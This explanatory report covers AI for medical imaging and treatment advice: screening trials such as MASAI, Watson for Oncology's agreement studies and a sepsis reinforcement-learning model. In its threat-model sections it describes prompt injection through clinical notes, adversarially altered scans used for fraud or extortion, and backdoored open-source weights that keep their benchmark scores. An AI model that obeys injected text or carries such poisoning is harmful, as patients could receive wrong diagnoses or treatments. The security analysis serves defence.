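# AI for treatment recommendation and medical imaging: how it works and how robust it is

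## What these systems are and what robustness means

Hospitals use AI models to read medical images and help choose treatments. An imaging model takes a scan and returns a finding, such as the outline of a suspicious lump or the probability that the patient has one. A treatment model takes a patient's records and returns a ranked list of options or a draft plan. Both are forms of clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician information or a recommendation about a particular patient. Robustness is how well such a model maintains its performance when its inputs differ from those its developers tested it on, whether the difference is accidental or deliberate.

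A hypothetical case shows how doctors might use both kinds of system. A 66-year-old woman has a chest CT scan because of a stubborn cough. An imaging model marks a small nodule in her right lung, and the radiologist looks, agrees and describes it in the report. A biopsy shows cancer. Her oncologist then opens a different program, which uses her age, the stage of the tumour, her test results and her other illnesses to rank treatments. It ranks surgery first and warns against a drug that her kidneys would not tolerate. The oncologist chooses the treatment, but software has influenced how closely the radiologist looked at one spot and which treatment the oncologist considered first.

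### From "cognitive computing" to neural networks

In 2015 a vendor might well have sold the oncologist's program as "cognitive computing". IBM took up the phrase around the time that Watson, its question-answering computer, beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. At a colloquium for the company's centenary that October, cognitive computing was one of four "grand challenges" (Wladawsky-Berger, 2011). Kelly, who ran IBM Research, announced "the era of cognitive computing" in his *Preface* to the 2013 book *Smart Machines*.

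*Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, Kelly's article for the Computing Research Association, gives IBM's own definition of cognitive systems as ones that "learn at scale, reason with purpose, and naturally interact with humans". Kelly preferred "cognitive" to "artificial" to rule out sentience and autonomy. In his view, the machine would augment human judgement and leave the goals and common sense to people. He wrote that oncologists were already testing ways to use such systems to interpret a patient's clinical information and find individual, evidence-based treatments.

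This definition describes what cognitive systems are meant to achieve, and it offers only two usable ways to tell them from ordinary programs. Their outputs are probabilistic, where older software followed fixed rules, and they can work on "unstructured" data such as free text, which Kelly put at 80 percent of the world's data. Almost any machine-learning model meets both criteria, so the label never identified a specific technology. It was also easily extended to new products. According to Kelly (2015), in *The Rise of Cognitive Business*, Watson had grown from one application built on five core technologies into 28 "cognitive services", including visual recognition and "personality insights". In medicine, the label was applied mainly to Watson for Oncology, which McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, describe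 as a cognitive computing system that sorts cancer treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

Most of these systems now use neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. To train a classifier, developers collect scans that experts have labelled, say "nodule" or "no nodule", run them through the network, measure how far each output is from its label and adjust the weights to shrink the gap. They repeat this until the outputs match the labels well enough. The trained network takes a new scan as a grid of brightness values and produces a score between 0 and 1. Somebody has to choose the score above which the software flags the scan. A similar kind of network labels every point in the image instead of the image as a whole, which produces an outline of, for example, a nodule. Both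 kinds learn whatever patterns separate the labelled examples, without anyone specifying what a nodule looks like. A radiologist might or might not recognise those patterns as medically meaningful.

A large language model (LLM) is trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, given the words so far. Further training on example answers and human ratings teaches it to respond usefully to questions. To get a treatment suggestion, software combines the patient's notes, an instruction and perhaps some passages from a guideline into one text, which the model continues. Because the instruction and the notes are in the same text, the model can follow text in a note as if its operator had written it, which is called prompt injection. The model also gives reasons for its answer, but *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) warns that an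 LLM can produce plausible reasons for a wrong conclusion.

A vision-language model (VLM) accepts images as well as text. Part of the network converts an image into the same kind of numbers the model uses to represent words, so a doctor can submit a chest X-ray and ask a question about it in ordinary English.

### The route of a scan and the route of a recommendation

*Creating a Medical Imaging Workflow Based on FHIR, DICOMweb, and SVG* lists six systems that a hospital has to connect, for ordering, scheduling, imaging, storing, inspecting and reporting. They communicate through two standards, DICOM for images and HL7 for other medical information, such as the message that a scan has finished. A DICOM file contains the image and a header with the patient's identity, the scanner settings and a description of the series. The scanner sends its files to the picture archiving and communication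 system (PACS), which Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) describe in *CT-GAN* as a network around a central server that receives scans, stores them and retrieves them for radiologists.

*A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024) describes how a US health system with several hospitals ran a model that looked for fatty liver on abdominal CT scans doctors had ordered for other reasons. Once the technologist marks a scan as complete, the archive checks the procedure code, leaves out redundant reformatted copies and prompts the PACS to send the rest to a cloud server over a private connection. There, a program called an orchestrator decides whether the model should run. It checks the code again, analyses the images to confirm that the patient received no contrast dye, and tests whether the slices have a suitable and even thickness.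 If the scan passes these checks, the model outlines the liver and spleen and computes the average density of each.

The system sends copies of the scan, with the organs outlined, to the PACS, where the radiologist can quickly check whether the model measured the right thing. It sends the measurements to the reporting software, which inserts them into the radiologist's text when he or she opens a template. The team set a ten-minute limit for the whole process because the results have to be ready by the time the radiologist opens the study. Other products put their results into the worklist, the queue of studies waiting for a radiologist, and may move a case that looks urgent towards the front.

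The double check for contrast dye is needed because dye makes the liver look denser, and the model would still return a number for such a scan. Labels alone are not a reliable safeguard. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), five radiology societies caution that the names of studies and series vary a great deal and that DICOM headers may be incomplete. They suggest using image-analysis models to establish what a file contains. Even a correct result may not appear as the model's maker intended, because some PACS viewers still do not support the standard formats for a model's measurements and outlines, according to *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

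A treatment model takes its input from the electronic health record. Some of the record is structured, such as age, laboratory values and the medication list, but much of the rest is prose, such as clinic notes, letters from other hospitals and pathology reports. Software either extracts the items the model uses or passes it the full text, sometimes with documents retrieved by a search. The model returns a recommendation, which a clinician accepts, edits or ignores. Whatever the clinician accepts becomes an order that a pharmacist or nurse acts on.

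That human step is a design choice. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, describe a discharge assistant that drafts instructions and prepares medication changes but cannot update the medication list until a clinician approves. A hospital could instead let the software make the change itself. Goh and colleagues treat permissions beyond what the task requires as a hazard in their own right, because a manipulated model can do more harm when it has more access.

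The two routes also meet when the radiologist's report enters the health record and becomes text input for the treatment model. If the scan was misread, the oncologist can receive both a mistaken report and a ranked list of treatments implicitly based on it, and the two will appear to agree.

### Measuring performance

Suppose 1,000 people have a chest scan and 50 of them have lung cancer. The model flags 45 of the 50, so its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, is 90%. It also flags 95 of the 950 people without cancer and leaves the other 855 unflagged, so its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, is also 90%. Even so, fewer than a third of the 140 people it flags have cancer. Lowering the threshold for flagging a scan would catch more cancers but cause more false alarms, and raising it would do the reverse.

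Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is also 90% in this example. A model that never flagged anybody would score 95%, so a single accuracy figure can be misleading when a disease is rare. Treatment advice is harder to score because specialists often disagree about the right answer, so researchers commonly count how often the software and the specialists choose the same option instead.

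Attack success rate is the share of attempted manipulations that produce the wrong output the attacker wanted. If an attacker alters the 45 correctly flagged scans and the flag disappears from 36 of them, the rate is 80%. The rate means little unless readers know how much the attacker could change in each scan and how many attempts were allowed. It also matters whether the count includes scans the model already got wrong, since these would inflate the rate.

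### Accuracy, chance and attack

Accuracy describes average performance on ordinary cases. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is now revising, asks developers to measure it on test cases representative of the expected conditions of use. Robustness, in the definition that NIST borrows from an international standard, is the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Everything then hangs on which circumstances. Write *f* for the model, *x* for a scan and *y* for the true answer:

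- Accuracy is the share of ordinary cases in which *f(x)* = *y*.
- Robustness to chance variation is the same share among cases from somewhere else, such as a new scanner, another hospital or an unusual group of patients. The difference between the old cases and the new ones is a distribution shift.
- Robustness to an attacker is the share of cases in which *f(x + δ)* = *y* for every change *δ* that the attacker may make, up to a limit *ε*, the perturbation budget.

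The last of these is a worst case because it covers every change within the budget, so a model can do well on the first two and very badly on the third. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered to force an error, are not random and fill only a small part of the space of possible images. A tester who adds random noise to scans will therefore hardly ever find one, whereas an attacker searches for them. Text needs a different unit for the budget, since a sentence added to a clinic note has no size comparable to a change in brightness. A tester might allow one added sentence or one altered laboratory value.

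Accidental and deliberate changes can look alike in a single image, but an attacker who meets a defence can try something else. When a hospital corrects for a new scanner's settings, by contrast, it has dealt with that problem until the settings change.

Researchers use the word "robustness" loosely. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) found that it covers eight things: accidental changes to the input, data from new settings, deliberate attacks, missing data, mistaken training labels, rare outcomes, the choice of which features to measure, and the way developers build and train the model. Writers on security often use it only for attacks. A vendor's claim that a model "is robust" is therefore uninformative unless the vendor specifies what it is robust to. NIST also distinguishes resilience, the ability to return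 to normal function after something goes wrong, from security, which includes resilience as well as measures to prevent, withstand and respond to attacks. For example, a hospital with good backups might be resilient but still have a model that is easy to fool.

### Who would attack, and how

Robustness to "an attacker" is still too vague to test without a threat model, which specifies who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's classification of such attacks, also sorts them by the stage of the model's life when they happen and by whether the system is predictive, like a classifier, or generative, like an LLM.

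Money is the most obvious motive for an attack. Mirsky and colleagues describe a hypothetical patient who takes out disability insurance, stages an accident, adds a small brain haemorrhage to his own scan and files a claim. Doctors and hospitals can commit fraud less conspicuously through "upcoding", which Finlayson and colleagues describe as picking the diagnostic codes that pay best. They cite an estimate that medical fraud in the United States cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, and they expected insurers to start demanding an algorithm's confirmation before paying for some diagnoses. Providers and insurers would then have reasons to manipulate the algorithm in opposite directions. A company running a drug trial has a similar motive if a model judges from scans whether the drug works. With LLMs, the target could be the treatment recommendation, and *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning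 attacks threaten medical large language models* names pharmaceutical companies and healthcare providers among those who might want to manipulate it.

An attacker can extort a hospital without targeting a particular patient. In another scenario from Mirsky and colleagues, the attacker alters a handful of scans in a hospital's archive and demands payment for revealing which ones. The hospital must then doubt every scan in the archive. Revenge, political sabotage and murder, which are also on their list, often require a specific victim, and the attacker may first have to arrange for that person to have a scan.

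Attackers' knowledge of the model varies just as widely. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which change will do the most harm. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Black-box attackers can narrow this gap. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2018 that nearly all the successful published medical image models started from the same small set of public networks, so an attacker could build a substitute, work out an attack on it and try that attack on the real model. Attackers may also have the weights of a hospital's LLM, because anyone can download an open-source LLM and hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own premises have good reason to use one.

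A hospital's own arrangements matter most for what an attacker can access. A patient controls little beyond the documents he hands over. A technician or IT administrator with a grudge has a legitimate password and can access the scans themselves, before or after they enter the archive. Mirsky and colleagues report that some hospitals have exposed their PACS to the internet, on purpose or by accident, so outsiders sometimes need no accomplice. An attack can also start with a supplier, before a model reaches the hospital. Goh and colleagues describe how an attacker could alter the weights of an open-source model so that it makes false medical claims but keeps its benchmark scores, and the hospital that installs it would notice nothing wrong. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) estimates that a single compromised vendor could affect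 dozens to hundreds of institutions.

Researchers constructed most of these scenarios, and showing a motive and an opportunity for an attack does not show that one has happened. A fair objection to the fraud cases is that people already defraud insurers on a huge scale without touching an AI model, and that a cheat could simply submit a scan of someone who really is ill. Finlayson and colleagues answer the second point. Medical images are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could catch the swap by comparing a new scan with the patient's earlier ones, while a subtly altered scan of the right patient would pass. Where nobody makes that comparison, swapping scans remains the easier fraud, and a test that covers only subtle alterations would miss it.

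## How AI reads a scan and reaches the radiologist

Whether an altered or unusual scan harms a patient depends on what the software does with it and who looks at it afterwards. Breast screening shows this best, because programmes screen many women in a standard way and researchers have tested AI there in randomised trials. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either suspects cancer, a consensus meeting or an arbitrator usually decides whether to call the woman back, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains. This takes a lot of work from radiologists, who are scarce. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*.

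### From image to score

A screening examination usually consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast. The software first preprocesses them: it checks which breast and which angle each image shows, cuts away the black background, shrinks the image to the size the network requires and rescales the brightness so that images from different machines look alike. Careless shrinking can blur away signs of cancer before the network receives the image, because some early cancers show up only as a cluster of calcium specks, each a fraction of a millimetre across.

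The network then scores suspicious regions, and the software combines those scores into one for the whole examination, often on a scale from 1 to 10. The score is a ranking, not a probability of cancer. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, researchers ran an AI system on 13,896 past examinations, a sample enriched to include 1,254 cancers. The system gave the top score to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40.0% of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening round. Some of the interval cancers were presumably too small for any reader to see at screening.

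A software update can change which cancers an AI model flags, even if the hospital still acts on the same score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one commercial model. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and the newer version to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers with that score hardly changed.

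The result can reach the radiologist as a mark on the image. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, shows a 71-year-old woman's tumour that the software has outlined and given a level of suspicion. Other products change a scan's place in the worklist or return a measurement, and the newest kind drafts the report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists examples of the first three in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*: Genius AI Detection marks mammograms, BriefCase-Triage prioritises cases, and Bunkerhill Abdominal Aortic Quantification measures the body's main artery. A measurement error of a few millimetres is harmless unless the artery is close to the size at which surgeons operate.

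### Ten thousand mammograms

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have breast cancer, which is roughly the real rate. Software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 93% flags 54 of the cancers and misses 6. It also flags 7% of the 9,940 women without cancer, or about 696. Only about one in 14 of the 750 women flagged has cancer.

Lowering the threshold to catch more of the missed cancers might increase sensitivity to 95% and reduce specificity to 88%. The software would then find three more cancers and produce about 500 more false alarms. Raising the threshold instead might reduce false alarms to about 300 but double missed cancers to 12. These figures are invented, but real ones also shift with the threshold, so researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which covers all thresholds at once. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen examination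 with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

Whether 696 false alarms are tolerable depends on what a flag triggers. If every flag brought a woman back for more tests, the programme would recall 7.5% of women, more than three times the 2.0 to 2.2% that *Augmentation or erosion?* gives for a large Swedish trial. If a flag only sent the mammogram to a second radiologist, it would add 750 readings, far fewer than the 10,000 second readings that a double-reading programme does now.

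The result of a comparison between software and people also depends on the software's threshold. To make their comparison fair, the Norwegian researchers set the threshold so that the software's specificity matched the first radiologist's, which was 97.6%. The software's sensitivity was then 68.3%, compared with 68.6% for the radiologist.

### What a miss does

How much the six missed cancers matter depends on how much of the reading the screening programme has handed to the software. The most cautious arrangement adds the software to two human readers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes this arrangement in the British GEMINI study, where the human readers worked as usual and could not see the software's result. If they decided against recall but the software recommended it, two or three senior readers looked again with the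 suspicious region marked. When the software misses a cancer under this arrangement, the woman still receives ordinary care, while false alarms take up senior readers' time. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar scheme in an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, where an examination with a high enough software score went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it.

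More commonly, the radiologist sees the software's marks while reading the scan. She still looks at every image, so a finding the software misses should leave her no worse off than reading alone, unless the absence of a mark reassures her. That would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. In one reader study that *ESR Essentials* cites, this kind of help raised sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%, with almost no change in reading time.

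If software reorders a worklist but fails to flag a brain haemorrhage, that scan waits longer than it would have without the software, because flagged cases move ahead of it. A hospital that timed only the flagged patients would see the improvement but not this delay. Screening clinics can also use AI to prioritise patients. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a programme that used Mirai, a free and open-source model, to speed up the evaluation of women at high risk.

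Triage can also decide how many people read a scan. If only high-scoring mammograms go to two radiologists, a cancer that the software scores low is still read by one. Replacing one of the two radiologists with software relies on it more, because it then supplies one of the two readings for every woman. In the Norwegian sample, radiologists found 69 cancers that the software had scored below 10, and 21 of those were flagged by only one of the two radiologists. If software that flags only a score of 10 had replaced that radiologist, nobody would have flagged the cancer.

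In the most automated arrangement, no human reads the mammograms with the lowest scores. A cancer the AI misses then goes undetected until the next screening round or until the woman notices a lump. In the Norwegian sample, 3,049 examinations, or 22%, had a score of 1, and 26 of them belonged to women with cancer. Radiologists had caught three of those cancers. The other 23 were interval cancers, found after two radiologists had also passed the mammograms as clear. On this evidence, human reading adds little for the lowest-scoring group, at least on ordinary images. But a radiologist who opens a scan can also notice that it is corrupted or belongs to somebody else, and this arrangement removes that check.

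### The evidence from screening

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a trial in the Swedish screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial AI product. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations that the software scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot lesions. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, an increase of 29%, while their reading workload fell by 44%.

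Some cancers found by screening would never have troubled the woman, so finding more is not a benefit in itself. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88. The investigators had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio was 0.65 to 1.18, which met that criterion.

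The trial did not show a decrease in interval cancers, because the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is true of the counts but is a stronger claim than the statistics support. The trial did show that Swedish radiologists could do a little over half the usual reading without a large increase in interval cancers.

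Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Chance may explain part of the gap between 76 and 11. Apart from that, most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have surfaced later, so finding them early may help, but others might never have. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel leans towards a real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up should help to settle the question.

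More recent studies of triage go further in removing human readers, on weaker evidence. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study by Moshina and colleagues of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations, which use X-rays from several angles to reconstruct the breast in slices. The AI software had an AUC of 0.93. If it read every examination first and passed only the high-risk ones to a radiologist, human reading would fall by about 70%, and the programme would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had originally found. Going from two readers to one saves at most 50%, so a cut of that size means that no human reads some of the scans. The study was retrospective, with the software run on old examinations, so its results did not affect any woman's care.

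*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, at slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). Both sensitivities are lower than MASAI's, but this study followed women for 39 months, so many cancers that appeared long after the scan would have counted as misses. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the software cut reading time by 32% and increased detection by 17.7%. The team then ran the system live at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, and had to recalibrate its threshold because the new data differed from the old.

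England launched a larger trial in November 2026 that is to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

Trials like MASAI do not test manipulated inputs. MASAI used ordinary mammograms, and its 80.5% figure is an average over them. An attacker would choose which mammogram to alter and how. Under MASAI's reading rule, lowering a score from 10 to 9 would mean that one radiologist read the mammogram instead of two, and that radiologist would have no particular reason to be suspicious. A trial ten times the size would not measure this risk any better, because adversarial examples hardly ever arise by chance.

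### How many devices are on the market

IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, which covers decisions up to 29 June. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, or 76%, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Cardiovascular medicine is second with 154.

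The 1,230 entries on the FDA's list include whole MRI and ultrasound machines, in which AI may only help to form the image rather than read it, and some machines appear more than once. The list also leaves out some devices. The FDA compiles it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and warns that it is not comprehensive.

Few of these products have been tested in a trial like MASAI. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices cleared by early December 2025 to a registered prospective trial. Only three devices had studies that looked at outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

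### Models that draft the report

A vision-language model can also draft the report on a new scan, and the radiologist then corrects and signs it. Developers train the model on past scans paired with the reports radiologists wrote about them.

A hospital can make a mammography model more cautious by lowering the score at which it flags a scan, but a model that drafts reports has no such threshold. If it misses a collapsed lung, the draft may say fluently that the lungs are normal, as a great many reports in its training data did. Whether the radiologist catches the error then depends largely on whether they study the scan before or after reading the draft.

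Mesko writes that, as of September 2026, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a large language model. This is hard to verify from the FDA's device list because the agency was still exploring how to tag such devices. IntuitionLabs mentions a 2026 clearance for a triage product built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. That does not necessarily contradict Mesko, since a foundation model can score scans without generating text. The FDA (2026) has asked manufacturers, clinicians and the public how it should evaluate generative devices.

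The evidence for vision-language models is also different. MASAI counted cancers in women, whereas developers of these models rely heavily on sets of questions about medical images, as Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) write in *Aloe-Vision*. Many of the questions are faulty, and they have been public for so long that the answers may have been in a model's training data. To avoid these problems, the team assembled 301 newer questions from the exams that Spanish doctors and nurses take to enter specialist training. But even a sound exam question asks about something the examiner already knows is there. A report has to mention findings nobody asked about, so a high exam score is weak evidence that a draft report will be complete.

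Unlike MASAI, Guasch-Martí and colleagues tested how models handle misleading information. They used a benchmark of 24,311 samples, most of which pair a medical image with such information, for example a false caption printed on the picture or a wrong answer suggested in the question. They found that current models remain vulnerable to it.

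## How AI systems recommend treatment

Treatment advice is harder to check than screening results. A cancer that screening misses is usually found later, so researchers can count the misses. But each patient gets one treatment, and nobody learns how that patient would have done on another. Developers have tried three approaches to this problem. IBM's Watson for Oncology copied the choices of expert doctors. The AI Clinician, a research program for sepsis, learned from old records which choices tended to precede survival. Newer systems use an LLM to apply written guidelines to a patient's notes.

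### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology used more than 100 patient attributes, according to The Hospitalist. IBM said the software could extract much of this information from medical records, but staff had to type it in at hospitals that had not linked the two systems. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT, describes a nurse at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida who spent about 90 minutes a week entering data before she clicked "Ask Watson". The program then returned three lists of treatments, with "recommended" in green, "for consideration" in orange and "not recommended" in red, along with supporting articles.

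The ranking came entirely from doctors at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, though many users believed it came from those articles. The literature search only supplied supporting material, which might not actually support the recommendation. A South Korean surgeon told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose breast cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, citing a study of patients whose cancer had.

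According to McNamara and colleagues, experts at Memorial Sloan Kettering trained the breast cancer version by scoring the program's options on more than 550 test cases, and IBM fed the scores back into the system. STAT's reporters sat in on a session where doctors had to decide what Watson should recommend when a bladder tumour persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The doctors had to assign the colours even though there were few options and little evidence for any of them. The training did not take account of whether earlier patients had lived or died. One of the lead trainers called the hospital's influence "a very unapologetic bias", and argued that long experience is the next best thing to randomised trials.

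IBM's own staff doubted the cases used to train Watson. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) summarises internal documents obtained by STAT. According to them, one or two doctors had trained the system on invented patients. In one example, Watson recommended a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, despite a warning against giving the drug to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed such errors had occurred in system testing, not in advice to real patients. It also defended the invented cases, arguing that standards change quickly and old records show how doctors used to treat cancer. That is a reasonable defence of invented cases in general, but it does not address the complaint that so few doctors had decided which answers were right.

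### The Manipal studies

IBM's main evidence for the product was how often it agreed with specialists. The best-known studies come from the Manipal cancer centre in Bengaluru, India, where a tumour board of 12 to 15 specialists meets every week. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), which has several IBM authors, reports 93% agreement on 638 breast cancers. A case counted as agreement if Watson had marked the board's choice either "recommended" or "for consideration".

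The board made its decisions between 2014 and 2016, whereas Watson gave its answers in 2016. To allow for new treatments, the board reviewed every case in which the two disagreed a second time, without seeing Watson's answer. Agreement was 73% before this review, a figure that IBM also published. Of the about 170 disagreements, roughly three-quarters became agreements. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, objects that this procedure could only raise the figure, because the board never reconsidered the cases in which it had agreed with Watson and might since have changed its mind. He also notes that in the first comparison the board's choice matched a "recommended" treatment in only 46% of cases. The other matches came from the "for consideration" list, and the paper does not give its length.

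Two oncology trainees had also read the records and entered the data by hand. Coiera suspects they did the harder part of the work. Nobody tested whether the two would have entered the same case the same way.

Agreement was lower for older patients and for the earliest and most advanced cancers. When the team first presented the study in 2016, ecancer reported agreement of nearly 80% for cancers that had not spread and 45% for those that had. Both figures are below the article's 90% for all cases, so they presumably use a stricter definition of agreement.

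A later Manipal study covered 1,000 patients. Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, in *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, give these rates:

| Cancer | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 620 | 92% |
| Lung | 130 | 89% |
| Colon | 126 | 81% |
| Rectal | 124 | 93% |

The abstract gives an overall rate of 92%, but the four rates average about 90%. The board saw Watson's advice after making its own decision, and changed that decision in 136 cases (13.6%). In 55% of these, it said that Watson had provided recent evidence for a newer treatment. Somashekhar and colleagues call the 13.6% an "incremental advantage". That assumes every change was an improvement, but the abstract reports no patient outcomes that could confirm this.

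### Why agreement is weak evidence

If Watson agreed with a board that was already right, the patient would have received the right treatment without it. Software can improve on the board's decisions only where the two differ, and every such case lowers the software's score in an agreement study. The board and the software can also agree on the wrong treatment. Watson reproduced the preferences of one American hospital, so doctors with similar training would tend to agree with it whether or not those preferences were good for patients.

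The rates varied with local practice. At a hospital in Copenhagen, doctors agreed with Watson in about 33% of cases and dropped the project, complaining that it put too much weight on American studies. IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* reports 49% agreement for some stomach cancers at a South Korean hospital and attributes this to differences in guidelines and drug availability. The highest agreement STAT found was at a hospital in Mongolia, where doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. That hospital had no cancer specialists, so the figure measures how much its doctors relied on Watson rather than whether Watson was right.

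The Mongolian hospital is also the strongest example in Watson's favour. Most cancer patients in the world never have a tumour board discuss them, and Somashekhar told STAT that even at Manipal the board discussed only one case in six. A general doctor with no specialist to ask might well do better with Watson if it could recommend what a specialist would have chosen. McNamara and colleagues tested something close to this with ten oncologists who did not specialise in breast cancer. These oncologists chose a "recommended" or "for consideration" treatment in 75.5% of cases without Watson and 95.3% with it. But Watson assigned those labels, so the oncologists would have scored just as well by deferring to it when it was wrong. Breast cancer specialists hardly changed their choices, and they continued to pick "not recommended" treatments in about a tenth of cases.

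A trial could have tested whether Watson helped patients by giving it to some hospitals and not others, then following their patients. Andrew Norden, a former deputy health chief at IBM, told STAT that this was unnecessary because nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes either. The comparison is poor because nearly everybody dies without a parachute, so its benefit is obvious, whereas survival on two chemotherapy regimens may differ by only a few percentage points, which doctors cannot see without a trial. The rules on decision support software in the United States and South Korea did not require IBM to run a trial before selling Watson.

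IBM had discontinued Watson for Oncology by July 2021, according to Advisory Board's *10 years ago, IBM's Watson threatened to disrupt health care. What happened?* (2021). In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell data and analytics assets from its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion. The deal did not include the core Watson technology (Ridley, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*).

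### The AI Clinician

Reinforcement learning scores treatment decisions by the patient's outcome instead of an expert's opinion. It finds the sequence of decisions with the highest total reward. A chess program can learn this by playing millions of games, but a medical program cannot experiment on patients, so it has to learn from doctors' past decisions.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) did this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Doctors treat the dangerously low blood pressure in sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. They often disagree about how much of each to give. The team used about 17,000 intensive care stays from a Boston hospital to build the model and about 79,000 from other American hospitals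 to test it. The model has four parts:

- The state is the patient's condition during a four-hour period. The team took 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, and sorted similar patients into 750 groups.
- The action is one of 25 combinations, made up of five dose levels of fluid and five of vasopressor.
- The reward is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies.
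- The policy is a table that gives one action for each of the 750 states.

To fill in the table, the program counts how often patients in state *s* who received action *a* were in state *s′* four hours later. This gives the probabilities *P(s′ | s, a)*. It then calculates the value of each action from the value of the states it leads to:

*Q(s, a)* = Σ *P(s′ | s, a)* × [*r* + *γ* max *Q(s′, a′)*]

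The sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. The reward *r* is zero until the stay ends, and *γ* is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The program repeats the calculation until the values stop changing, and the policy then picks the action with the highest *Q* in each state. Overall, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given.

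### Judging a policy from old records

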